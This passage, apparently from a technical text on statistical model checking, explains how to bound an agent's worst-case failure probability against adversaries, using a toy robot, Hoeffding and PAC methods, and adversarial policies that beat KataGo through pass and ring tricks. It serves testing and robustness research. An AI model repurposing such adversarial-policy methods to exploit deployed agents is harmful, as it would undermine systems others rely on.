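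The searches are also less varied than the formula suggests. They all start from the same adversary and differ only through random sampling. Legay and colleagues point out that the method relies on this randomness to reach different local maxima. Using more runs in each round reduces the randomness, so the searches become more alike and the chance of finding the true maximum may fall. In the extreme case, every search ends at the same adversary, and 13 searches are no more likely to find the maximum than one.

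For some false claims, the probability p that a search refutes the claim is zero. The algorithm considers only memoryless adversaries, so apart from errors in the final test, no number of searches will refute the false bound of 0.305 for the robot. A tester who assumes p = 0.3 will still report 99% confidence in that bound after 13 searches and 99.99% after 26.

Legay and colleagues also describe it as an open problem, for their own method of drawing adversaries at random, how to be confident that the best candidate is near the optimum. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) still quotes both the concession by Henriques and colleagues and the objection that their algorithm does not in general converge to the optimum.

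The gap can be large. Henriques and colleagues generated random models in which no part of the state space mattered more than any other. After five hours of training, the best adversaries typically reached a probability of around 20%, while the optimum was above 60% in most cases. A tester who then claimed a bound of 25% would usually have been wrong by a factor of more than two. In these models the algorithm had to learn and store choices for the whole state space, so it slowed down as the stored adversary grew.

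### Why training falls short

There are several ways to end up with an adversary that is too weak, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Found | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted reward | Robot, reward for failure at the next step only | 0.059 | 0.311 |
| Local optimum | Robot, small improvements to a bystander who always crosses | 0.059 | 0.311 |
| Too little memory | Legay and colleagues' two-state model, memoryless coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.81 |
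| Too small a class | Robot, at most one crowding move allowed in the test | 0.059 | 0.311 |
| Too little training | Henriques and colleagues' random models | about 0.2 | over 0.6 |
| Rare good adversaries | A failure that needs 20 exact choices, 10,000 random tries | usually 0 | 1 |

Discounting later rewards can have the same effect as rewarding only the next step. Suppose each step of delay reduces the reward by 1%. A failure 500 steps from now then counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. An attack that takes 500 steps and succeeds half the time scores about 0.003, while one that causes failure immediately with probability 0.01 scores 0.01. Training would steer the adversary toward the second attack, although the first is fifty times as likely to cause a failure. Scoring whole runs without a discount removes this error, but the adversary then has to learn from rewards that arrive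 late.

A local optimum can trap a search even if the reward is right. A memoryless bystander who always crosses causes failure with probability 0.059. If it starts crowding a normal robot but still crosses when the robot is disoriented, that probability falls to 0.015. If it only learns to crowd a disoriented robot, nothing changes, because it never meets one. It has to change both habits to reach 0.300, and a search that accepts only improvements will stop before that. Gradual training has the same difficulty, because crowding a normal robot slightly more often makes failure less likely as long as the bystander crowds a disoriented robot less than about 15% of the time.

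Using a larger class of adversaries solves the problem of too little memory but may make good adversaries rarer. If the robot's bystander is allowed to remember the whole run, the share of deterministic candidates that reach at least 0.300 drops from a quarter to a sixteenth.

The last row of the table describes a system built like a combination lock. The environment makes 20 two-way choices, and the agent fails only after one particular sequence of them. An adversary that knows the sequence causes failure with probability 1. Random choices produce it about once in a million runs, so 10,000 runs have a 99% chance of containing no failure. If they contain none, the exact 99% upper limit on the failure probability would be 0.0005.

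A learned agent that appears safe against one adversary can fail often against another. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021), Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal on a 6 × 6 grid while an adversary tried to collide with it. At the end of training, the collision rate was 0.00 against an adversary that patrolled five cells near the goal, 0.07 against one that patrolled three, and 0.41 against one that learned.

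Nouwou Mindom and colleagues also used PRISM to compute what they call formal guarantees on a Markov chain built from the agent's behaviour against the learning adversary. The chain includes that adversary's choices, so even an exact calculation holds only for that adversary. In a further test, they let the learning adversary see the cells around it. More information cannot lower the worst-case collision rate, but the measured rate was 0.39, slightly below the 0.41 without it, and varied much more between repetitions. The agent was still learning during these experiments, so none of these rates describes a frozen policy.

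The guarantee can also be false if the tester cannot choose the adversary's moves, as in a trial with real people in the hall. Ashok and colleagues assume that the tester chooses these moves or that the adversary plays fairly. They note that the adversary could otherwise avoid its best strategy during the test.

### Adversaries against Go programs

The best-documented case of a strong agent with a hidden weakness comes from the board game Go. Losing a game is a failure event, and the opponent of a frozen program faces an MDP. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search before each move is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

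Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries in games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They played successively stronger versions of KataGo during training, because an adversary that loses every game early on learns little.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked the program into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the same adversary then lost all 1,000 games. That result, analyzed with the methods for a single adversary, gives an upper limit of 0.5% on KataGo's probability of losing, with 99% confidence.

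They repeated the training against the repaired program. The new adversary won all 1,048 games when the program played without search and 1,007 of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Against the original program, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo can take more than an hour per move. The adversary loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

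KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. In May 2023, the new version won all 50 games against the ring adversary using only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits, which makes it stronger. The adversary still used the ring, in a slightly different way.

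Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. The first was nine rounds of training, in each of which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The second replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's structure.

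| Defended program | Adversary | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | final adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
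| Vision transformer | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier adversaries and lost only a few percent of its games to attacks it had trained against. A tester who used those adversaries would have reported a low failure probability, but the next adversary would have made the program fail more often than reported.

Three earlier programs in the series looked safer than the rest because the adversaries trained against them won comparatively few games. The final adversary also beat these three, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three programs were no more robust than the final one, and that the adversaries trained against them had become stuck in local minima. Ranking the programs by how often their own adversaries won would have put them in the wrong order.

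Attacks on the defended programs needed more computing power and usually won less often, and Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more adversarial training could make the computing power needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive. That would support a claim about how hard it is to find a harmful adversary, but a bound on p\* has to hold for that adversary however hard it is to find. Both groups describe their adversaries' win rates as lower bounds on how exploitable a program is.

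### Testing the adversary

Before relying on a trained adversary, a tester can check how good the search is. The simplest check is to plant a fault, as Henriques and colleagues did in their mutual-exclusion protocol. A search that misses the planted fault is weak, but one that finds it has only been shown to find faults like that one. Suppose a tester changes the robot so that crossing causes failure with probability 0.2 instead of 0.02. The worst bystander for this modified robot always crosses and reaches a failure probability of 0.488. The short-sighted bystander also always crosses, so it matches the worst case and passes the test, but on the real robot it misses more than four fifths of the risk.

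Planted faults should therefore include some that take preparation, memory or an unusual sequence of moves to trigger. Even then, the developer has to think of the type of fault in advance. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited KataGo's weakness for years, although many Go enthusiasts and professionals used the program.

Training adversaries by several independent methods is a stronger check, because the highest result shows the minimum amount by which the others underestimate the worst case. Tseng and colleagues trained one ring adversary without using any of the intermediate programs from the arms race. It won 81% of games against the final program when that program searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The arms race's own final adversary won 42% at 65,536 visits. Testing with only one of these adversaries would therefore give a misleading picture of the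 program at some search levels. It also helps to play every adversary against every version of the agent. The three Go programs that had seemed safer lost their advantage when tested this way.

If independent methods agree, they may still share a blind spot. Two different algorithms that consider only memoryless bystanders would both stop at 0.300.

A tester can also increase the adversary's training budget in steps and plot the failure probability found at each one. If the curve is still rising, the search hasn't finished. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the adversary may have settled on a weak attack. The separately trained ring adversary levelled off at 4% while a far more successful attack on the same program existed. The short-sighted bystander's curve would be flat from the moment the bystander learned to cross.

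The last check is to shrink the problem until an exact method can solve it, then compare the search's result with the true maximum. The search by Henriques and colleagues passed this check on the smaller CSMA models but sometimes missed the maximum on the largest. Shrinking the problem can remove the difficulty that makes the search fail. If the tester shortens the robot's horizon to one step, the short-sighted bystander is optimal, with a probability of 0.02. With two steps, it reaches 0.0396 against a worst case of 0.21.

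All these checks can expose a weak search, and a search that passes them deserves more trust than an unchecked one. But they cannot produce an upper bound, for a reason unrelated to the quality of the training. Suppose crowding never harms the robot in one hall, where the worst case is 0.059, but breaks it at once in a second hall, where the worst case is 1. Crossing has the same effect in both. If the tester's bystander always crosses, the data have exactly the same distribution in the two halls, so no calculation on those data can tell the halls apart. Any method that gives 0.074 in the first hall will give it equally often in the second.

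The same construction works for any set of adversaries that leaves some choice untried in some situation, since that choice might lead straight to failure. The combination lock has nearly the same effect with random adversaries that eventually try everything, because a harmless system and one with a worst-case failure probability of 1 produce identical data in 99% of tests. An upper bound needs either enough data on every choice in every situation that matters or an assumption about the untried choices.

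## Bounding failure over every adversary

A tester can get a sound upper bound by assuming the worst about every choice until samples show it to be harmless. Each choice in each situation gets an upper value, which its true failure probability has only a small, agreed chance of exceeding. This value is 1 for an untried choice and can fall as the tester collects samples. The tester certifies a bound only when the upper value at the start of the run is low enough.

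Write U_k(s, a) for the upper value of choice a in state s with k steps left. Backward induction still works, with observed frequencies P̂ in place of the true probabilities and an allowance c for sampling error:

U_k(s, a) = min{1, Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · U_{k−1}(s′) + c}, and U_k(s) = max over choices a of U_k(s, a).

With no steps left, U₀ is 1 in a failed state and 0 elsewhere. The allowance c depends on how often the tester has sampled a in s, and a pair (s, a) without samples keeps the value 1.

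Suppose the robot's tester has sampled crossing 2,000 times in each state and has never tried crowding. With one step left in N, the upper value is about 0.06 for crossing and 1 for crowding. U₁(N) is the larger of the two, so it is 1, and the upper value at the start of the run is also 1. The short-sighted bystander, who only crosses, can therefore no longer produce a false bound. If the tester adds 2,000 samples of crowding in each state, the upper value at the start drops to about 0.44, which is a true bound and already informative.

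### Upper-confidence Q-learning

In their 2020 paper on temporal-logic formulas, Wang and colleagues (not the group that attacked KataGo) turn this idea into an algorithm that also decides where to sample. It computes a lower value for each choice in the same way, subtracting the allowance instead of adding it. To check the claim that the worst-case failure probability is below b, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

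1. Set all upper values to 1 and all lower values to 0, except in states where the outcome is already certain.
2. For each remaining state and each number of steps left, pick the choice with the highest upper value and sample one next state.
3. Recompute the frequencies, the upper values and the lower values.
4. Accept the claim if the upper value at the start is below b, and reject it if the lower value at the start is above b. Otherwise return to step 2.

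A choice with a high upper value is either dangerous or poorly sampled, and in both cases another sample is useful. Choices that are clearly less dangerous soon stop being sampled. The saving depends on the model, because if all choices are equally dangerous, they all receive the same number of samples.

The allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality and equals √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)) after n samples, where δ′ is the error permitted for one interval. The published formula for the upper value appears to contain two misprints, "max" instead of "min" and the next states' lower values instead of their upper values. As printed, the formula would keep every upper value at 1 or more, so the algorithm could never accept a claim.

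Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops with probability one if the true maximum is not exactly b. They also prove that the answer is wrong with probability at most the sum of the permitted errors over all undecided states, choices and numbers of steps left. The robot has two live states, two choices and three steps, so a permitted error of 0.01/12 for each of the 12 combinations would give 99% confidence.

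### The problem of repeated looks

The proof of this error limit has a gap. The stopping time and the number of samples for each choice both depend on the results, but the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the intervals at the iteration where the algorithm stops, as though the tester had fixed the number of samples in advance. Chow and Robbins's scheme has the same flaw.

The stated limit can fail even in a very small case with one state, one choice and one step. The true failure probability is 0.50001, and the claim being tested is that it is below 0.5. The theorem limits the probability of accepting this false claim to at most δ. However, the observed proportion of failures behaves almost exactly like the proportion of heads from a fair coin. For a fair coin, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the proportion will at some point leave the Hoeffding band around 1/2, and by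 symmetry it leaves on the low side first half the time. As the true value approaches 0.5 from above, the chance of a false acceptance therefore approaches one half, whatever δ is. The error builds up slowly. For δ = 5%, a rough calculation puts the chance of a false acceptance within a million samples at a little over 10%. The accepted claim is wrong by only 0.00001, but a test reported at 95% confidence should still accept it at most 5% of the time.

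One remedy is to fix the number of samples in advance. Another is to use a confidence sequence, checked after every sample, which stays valid under adaptive sampling and stopping. For an allowance of 0.01, the robot would then need about 155,000 samples per pair of state and choice, compared with about 35,000 when the number is fixed. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies such sequences.

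Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. When Brázdil and colleagues revised their 2014 conference paper on learning-based verification, they found that one of its proofs had applied a bound for independent variables to dependent ones. They found a similar error in the reinforcement learning paper whose method they had built on.

### What proof costs compared with refutation

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten random models and on nine programs that roll two dice, with a 5% error limit. For each model, they checked one false claim and one true one. "Iterations" in the table is the number of times the algorithm went through step 2.

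| Random model | True maximum | False claim refuted | True claim proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 3 choices, 4 steps | 0.353 | below 0.25: 209 iterations, 0.02 s | below 0.45: 3,529 iterations, 0.19 s |
| 20 states, 4 choices, 5 steps | 0.223 | below 0.12: 338 iterations, 1 s | below 0.32: 9,353 iterations, 28 s |
| 40 states, 5 choices, 10 steps | 0.167 | below 0.08: 390 iterations, 27 s | below 0.26: 30,949 iterations, 2,122 s |

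Proving the true claim took between 5 and 95 times as many iterations as refuting the false one on the random models, and between 2 and 6 times as many on the dice programs. A proof has to cover every adversary, while a refutation needs only one that is harmful enough. The gap widens with the number of choices and steps. In the last row, each iteration samples up to 400 next states, one for each combination of state and steps left, so the proof used up to 12 million samples for a model with only 40 states.

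Every test returned the right answer, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Hoeffding's inequality being conservative. The thresholds were also 0.05 to 0.11 away from the true values, so the tests did not include the close cases in which repeated looks at the data are most likely to cause errors.

### A certified bound for the robot

With generative access, a tester can avoid the problem of repeated looks. The tester puts the simulated robot into N or D, makes the bystander cross or crowd, and records the next state. The tester repeats this a fixed number of times for each of the four state-action pairs. Backward induction on the observed frequencies then gives an estimate V̂₃(N) of the worst-case failure probability.

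The aim is to keep the error of each single step to at most 0.01. For a state s, a choice a and k steps left, the true value of the choice is

Q_k(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′).

This is the average of V_{k−1} over the possible next states. The tester doesn't know V_{k−1}, but it is a fixed function with values between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average over n samples. This average falls more than 0.01 below Q_k(s, a) with probability at most e^(−2n · 0.0001). There are 12 combinations of state, choice and time, and the total error may be at most 0.01. The tester therefore needs

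n ≥ ln(12/0.01) / (2 · 0.01²) = 35,451 samples per pair,

or 141,804 simulated steps in all. The same samples serve all three values of k, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the time left. Using the true V_{k−1} in this argument is essential. The estimated V̂_{k−1} comes from the same samples, so the tester could not treat its values at the sampled next states as independent.

With 99% confidence, then, all 12 averages are at most 0.01 too low. It follows by induction that

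V_k(s) ≤ V̂_k(s) + 0.01k for every state s and every k up to 3.

For k = 0, both values are known exactly. If the statement holds for k−1, then for every choice a

Q_k(s, a) ≤ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′) + 0.01
≤ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · (V̂_{k−1}(s′) + 0.01(k−1)) + 0.01
= Q̂_k(s, a) + 0.01k,

where Q̂_k is the estimate computed from the frequencies. The frequencies P̂ add up to 1, so the old error passes through unchanged and the new step adds 0.01. Taking the maximum over the choices on both sides completes the step. At the start of the run, this gives

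p\* = V₃(N) ≤ V̂₃(N) + 0.03.

Suppose the tester obtains these counts:

| State and choice | Outcome counted | Count in 35,451 samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, cross | F | 702 | 0.0198 |
| N, crowd | D | 17,800 | 0.5021 |
| D, cross | F | 715 | 0.0202 |
| D, crowd | F | 14,250 | 0.4020 |

Backward induction on these shares gives 0.313, so the tester can report with 99% confidence that the robot fails within three steps with probability at most 0.343, whatever the bystander does. The true worst-case probability is 0.311, and the tester bounded it without a trained adversary.

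The margin of 0.03 allows for the largest permitted error in the same direction at every step, but the actual error of the estimate is typically about 0.002. The number of samples needed drops quickly for looser claims. To show that the failure probability is at most 0.4, a tester could take 6,000 samples per pair, or 24,000 in all, and would almost always succeed.

### Testing every adversary instead

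The robot is small enough for a more direct method. Some deterministic adversary that uses only the state and the steps left achieves the worst case, and the bystander has just 32 such rules. A tester could run the robot against each of them and report the highest observed failure rate plus a margin. For a margin of 0.03 and 99% confidence over all 32 tests, each rule needs

ln(32/0.01) / (2 · 0.03²) = 4,484 runs,

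which makes 143,488 runs. Picking the highest of many estimates causes no trouble here, because the upper limits all hold at once. Most runs take three steps, so this method uses nearly three times as many simulated steps as sampling the four pairs.

The difference is much larger over a longer horizon. Over ten steps, the bystander decides in 19 situations, which gives 524,288 rules. Testing all of them to the same margin would take 5.2 billion runs. Sampling the four pairs takes 1.8 million steps, because there are now 40 combinations instead of 12 and each step may contribute an error of only 0.003.

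In general, with M pairs of state and choice, a horizon of T steps and a total margin ε, each pair needs

T² · ln(M · T/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. The total cost is roughly proportional to the number of pairs and to the square of the horizon, while the number of rules doubles with each new two-way decision. For ε = 0.03 and 99% confidence:

| Live states | Choices | Steps | Simulated steps needed | Deterministic rules |
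|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (robot) | 2 | 3 | 141,804 | 32 |
| 2 (robot) | 2 | 10 | 1.8 million | 524,288 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 1.6 billion | up to 2^10,000 |
| 1 million | 2 | 10 | 2.4 trillion | up to 2^10,000,000 |

Sampling pairs is therefore the only one of the two options that is feasible beyond toy models, and even that becomes slow. A simulator that computes a million steps per second would need about four weeks for the last row. A simulator slowed to a thousand steps per second by running a large neural network at each step would need about 75 years. Unlike a test against a single adversary, a bound over all of them requires more computation as the number of states grows, unless the tester can rule out most pairs early or show that they hardly matter.

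### Failure without a time limit

When a failure has no natural deadline, a tester may want to bound the probability that the agent ever fails. Ashok and colleagues give a method for doing this in MDPs. Its guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1−δ, the true maximum failure probability over all adversaries lies in an interval of a stated width.

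Their method learns an interval for each transition probability. It uses the samples of a choice to compute a cautious lower estimate of the probability of each observed next state. These estimates add up to less than 1. The method assumes that the remaining probability leads to certain failure when it computes the upper value, and to certain safety when it computes the lower value.

For example, suppose a tester crowds the disoriented robot 50 times and sees 20 failures and 30 recoveries. If each estimate may be wrong with probability 0.001, the allowance is √(ln(1,000)/100) = 0.263. The probability of recovery is then at least 0.337, and the probability of failure is at least 0.137. With one step left, the upper value is 1 − 0.337 = 0.663 and the lower value is 0.137, on either side of the true 0.4.

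In the experiments, the method simulated 10,000 runs, favouring choices with high upper values, then recomputed all the values and repeated both steps if the interval was still too wide. To keep the total error probability within δ across these repeated checks, the first computation can use half of δ, the next a quarter, then an eighth and so on. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues does not correct for repeated checks. The number of samples for each pair still depends on how the runs turn out, so a careful tester would also use intervals that hold for every possible count.

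Loops are the main difficulty when there is no time limit. Suppose the bystander gets a third choice, to wait, which leaves a normal robot normal. The upper value of waiting in N is then the upper value of N itself. If both start at 1, neither ever falls, however low the values of crossing and crowding are, because each is computed from the other. An end component is a set of states in which a run can stay forever under suitable choices. The remedy is to lower the upper value of every state in the component to the highest upper value of any choice that leaves it, or to zero if no choice leaves it and it contains no failure. Brázdil and colleagues report that the difficulty also affected exact tools. Until about a decade ago, the standard iterative method in popular model checkers computed only lower bounds when there was no deadline, and could stop far from the true value.

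A tester who only has samples must also decide whether a loop has an exit. Ashok and colleagues assume that every possible transition has at least a known probability p_min. If an exit existed, n samples would miss it with probability at most (1−p_min)^n. Suppose p_min = 0.02 and the hall has a charging dock that the robot has never left. After seeing the robot stay there 456 times, the tester can conclude that the dock has no exit, with an error probability of at most 0.0001, and set the dock's upper value to zero.

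This conclusion depends on the value of p_min being correct. Suppose the docked robot catches fire with probability 0.001 per step. There is a 63% chance of seeing no fire in 456 steps, and in that case the method would give the dock an upper value of zero. Without a time limit, the true failure probability from the dock is 1. Over three steps it is only 0.003, so a rare transition that invalidates a guarantee with no time limit may barely affect one with a short horizon.

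The method also covers stochastic games, in which one player tries to cause failure and another tries to prevent it. In states where the defender chooses, the method uses the lowest value among the choices instead of the highest. Where the defender may prefer to keep the run inside a loop, the method lowers the loop's upper value to that of the attacker's best exit. With a frozen policy, the defender has no open choices, and the game reduces to an MDP. A developer could use the game version if the policy left some decisions open, such as which of two braking modes to use.

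### Benchmark results

Ashok and colleagues tested the method on 16 models, 11 MDPs and five games, for 30 minutes each. They compared two levels of knowledge. In the black-box setting, the method knows only p_min and can observe the states it visits. In the grey-box setting, it also knows how many different next states each choice can lead to, so it can tell when it has seen them all. The missing probability then takes the value of the worst possible next state instead of 1. For the robot, this means that crowding in N cannot cause immediate failure. The table gives the width of the final interval for six of the MDPs:

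| Model | States | Share explored (grey box) | Width, grey box | Width, black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 100% | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| pacman | 498 | 18% | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 29% | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| wlan | 2,954 | 100% | 0 | 0.867 |
| rabin | 27,766 | 7% | 0 | 0.026 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 55% | 0.006 | 1 |

In the grey-box setting, the interval's width fell below 0.01 for 15 of the 16 models. In the black-box setting, it fell below 0.1 for only six, and for five the interval still ran from 0 to 1. Knowing which outcomes are possible, even without their probabilities, therefore made a large difference. The results for rabin and pacman show that a proof can be completed without visiting every state, since a low upper value can make large parts of a model irrelevant.

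An earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would have needed at least 10^338 simulated steps on 15 of these models before updating a single value. The user can stop the new method at any time and get an interval that is correct with the stated confidence, but it may be too wide to be useful. Ashok and colleagues prove that some schedule of simulations reaches any desired width, though this schedule requires an infeasible number of runs.

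### What a deadline makes unnecessary

A finite horizon removes several of these requirements. Every simulated run ends after T steps, so the tester doesn't have to recognize endless loops. End components cause no problems, because waiting uses up a step. The upper value of waiting with k steps left depends on the value with k−1 steps left, and the value is zero if the robot has no steps left and hasn't failed.

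The robot's proof also doesn't need the minimum transition probability, which Ashok and colleagues use to detect loops and to limit the number of next states among which they divide δ. The proof does neither. It averages the values of the sampled next states, and a rare next state missing from the samples can raise the true average only slightly, which the allowance of 0.01 already covers. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe PAC guarantees for finite horizons as straightforward and focus on unlimited ones.

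### Fewer samples for the same bound

In 2024, Meggendorfer and colleagues showed that methods of this type used more samples than necessary. They compared several improvements with the usual approach, which divides δ equally among all transitions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. The improvements don't change how the samples are collected, so testers can also use them on existing data.

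Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the Clopper-Pearson interval or the corrected Wilson interval reduced the required number of samples by a factor of about 1.3 on average. A choice with two possible next states needs only one estimate, because the two probabilities add up to 1. A tester can also merge chains of states, where each state has only one predecessor, and estimate the probability of passing through the chain as a whole. Together, the improvements that use only the structure of the model reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.75 on average and 3.1 at most.

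The largest savings come from looking at the property. If some choice in a state leads to the target with certainty, for instance, the maximum there is 1, and the tester doesn't have to estimate its other choices. Meggendorfer and colleagues first computed the interval that the old method obtains from a fixed set of samples, and then counted how many of those samples the new methods need for an equally narrow one:

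| Model and property | Width of the interval | Samples, old method | Samples, new methods | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf, deadline | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 |
| firewire, deadline | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 |
| csma, collisions | 0.111 | 9,240 | 637 | 15 |
| consensus, disagreement | 0.338 | 5,520 | 754 | 7 |
| wlan, deadline | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 |

The factor alone can be misleading. In the last row, the new methods use more than two million fewer samples, but an interval of width 0.914 barely narrows down the probability.

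Each of the robot's choices leads to at most two next states, so four intervals describe the whole model. A tester who knows which next states are possible can compute a 99.75% Clopper-Pearson interval for each state-action pair, then use the least favourable values in backward induction. All four intervals hold together with 99% confidence, and the resulting bounds apply to every horizon at once. About 4,400 samples per pair typically give an upper bound of 0.341, which is 0.03 above the true worst case. The Hoeffding calculation requires eight times as many samples.

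### What the bound assumes

All these methods need a finite set of states that the tester can tell apart. If the recorded state omits something important, the samples mix different situations. Suppose disorientation has a mild form, in which crowding causes failure with probability 0.2, and a severe form, in which it causes failure with probability 0.6. If the simulator produces both equally often and records both as D, the estimate converges to 0.4 and the bound to about 0.34. A bystander who can cause the severe form at will causes failure with probability 0.459, so the bound is false no matter how many samples are taken. A model with continuous positions or camera images has no finite list of states and needs additional arguments.

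The tester also needs enough samples for every pair that matters. This is simple with generative access, but if the simulator can only restart from the beginning, the tester has to steer the runs to the right states. For the robot, a bystander who crowds it whenever it is normal produces a usable sample from D in about three quarters of the runs, so collecting all the samples for the Hoeffding calculation would take about 95,000 runs. To avoid random sample counts, the tester should continue until every pair has at least 35,451 samples and use only the first 35,451 of each.

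Hard-to-reach states add little to the bound if the tester can show that they are hard to reach for every adversary. If no adversary can reach a state with probability above 0.001, leaving its upper value at 1 adds at most 0.001 to the bound. In the combination lock, however, an adversary that knows the right sequence always reaches the last stage. The upper value at the lock's start therefore stays at 1 until the tester has explored that sequence, and the method gives no useful bound before then.

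The transition probabilities must stay constant during the test, and the bound holds only until they change. If worn wheels raise the risk of crowding a disoriented robot from 0.4 to 0.5, the worst-case failure probability becomes 0.385, above the certified 0.343.

Finally, the tester must control the adversary's choices. If real people never crowd the robot during a trial, crowding keeps its upper value of 1, so the tester cannot certify the robot, but the bound remains sound. The bound becomes false if people crowd the robot more gently during the trial than they will later, because the samples then describe a different choice under the same name.

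## Extending the method beyond finite automata

So far, both the monitor and the system have had finitely many states. Giving the monitor infinitely many states changes little, because a test only needs a verdict on each run. A system with infinitely many states is harder to handle, because the upper bounds over all adversaries need samples for every state that matters, and a position, a speed or a network's memory can take infinitely many values.

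### Monitors with a counter, a stack or a clock

In a simulation, the monitor is an ordinary program that reads the run and returns a verdict by step T. It can use a counter to check whether the robot has had more near misses than deliveries, or a clock to add up the seconds the robot has spent disoriented. With a stack, it can check that the robot finishes nested tasks in the reverse of the order it started them. A finite automaton could also check this over a fixed number of steps, but it might need an enormous number of states. With three kinds of task, there are 3^10 = 59,049 ways to start ten tasks inside one another, and the automaton needs a separate state for each, while the program only needs a list with ten entries.

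The number of runs stays the same, because the sample-size formulas use only the verdicts, but each verdict has to be computable. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (Grover, Křetínský and colleagues, 2020) requires a program that decides whether a given state belongs to the target set, but not a description of the whole set. If "failure" means that a script written by the agent would never stop running, no monitor can decide every case, but a monitor can decide whether the script runs for more than a minute.

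Upper bounds over all adversaries require more samples and computation, because backward induction has to work on pairs of a system state and a monitor state. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) warns that this product can be exponentially larger than the original system. Most of the increase is in computation, because the monitor's next state follows from the system's next state, so the same samples serve every monitor state. If the robot's monitor counts disorientations as none, one or more than one, the Hoeffding calculation covers 36 combinations instead of 12, and the number of samples per pair of state and choice rises from 35,451 to 40,944. With a million monitor states, that number would be about 104,500, but backward induction would have to compute 12 million values.

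### Infinite systems and lower bounds

A lower confidence limit on p\* doesn't depend on the number of states either, because it comes from runs against a single adversary.

In *Learning optimal decisions for stochastic hybrid systems*, Niehage, Hartmanns and Remke (2021) apply this approach to systems that combine continuous motion with discrete choices and random events, such as a tank that fills at a changing rate while pumps break down at random times. Q-learning needs a table with finitely many rows, so they give the learner a discretised view in which many continuous states share a row. The simulator still computes the continuous motion. After training, they use SMC to estimate the probability of the property under the learned choices. They implemented the method in two tools, HYPEG for models based on Petri nets and modes for hybrid automata, and report that it quickly found near-optimal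 choices in two case studies.

The result is only a lower bound on the worst case. Coarse rows may weaken the adversary, but they cannot invalidate this bound, because the final runs measure the adversary's effect in the continuous system.

Niehage and colleagues also train prophetic adversaries. If the real environment has no foresight, a lower limit obtained with a prophetic adversary may lie above p\*, so the tester should use a nonprophetic one.

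### A robot with graded disorientation

We can give the robot infinitely many states by letting its disorientation vary continuously in severity. Let the severity x be the probability that a disoriented robot fails if the bystander crowds it. When crowding disorients a normal robot, x is drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.6. A disoriented robot that survives the next step returns to normal, and crossing works as before.

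The average severity is 0.4, the value in the original table. The worst bystander crowds a disoriented robot at every severity, so only this average matters and the worst-case failure probability over three steps is still 0.311. But the method for finite systems can no longer find this probability. If the simulator draws exact real numbers, no severity occurs twice, so almost every disoriented state remains untested and keeps an upper value of 1. Even if we knew exactly what happens to a normal robot, backward induction would give an upper value of 0.755 at the start, and more runs wouldn't lower it.

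There are four ways to get a lower upper bound, and each replaces the list of states with something else:

| Method | What it relies on | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse sampling | generative access | the horizon |
| Discretisation | a known limit on how fast risk changes between states | the number of continuous variables |
| Supermartingale certificate | known equations for the system | finding and checking the certificate |
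| Simple class of adversaries | evidence that the environment belongs to the class | the complexity of the class |

### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, estimate values only for states that the simulator produces. They developed the algorithm to help an agent choose good actions, but its estimate can also bound the adversary's success. To estimate the worst-case failure probability from state s with k steps left, the algorithm does the following:

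1. If k = 0, return 1 for a failed state and 0 otherwise.
2. For each choice, sample C next states from the simulator.
3. Estimate the value of each of these states with k−1 steps left, by the same procedure.
4. Average the C values for each choice and return the highest average.

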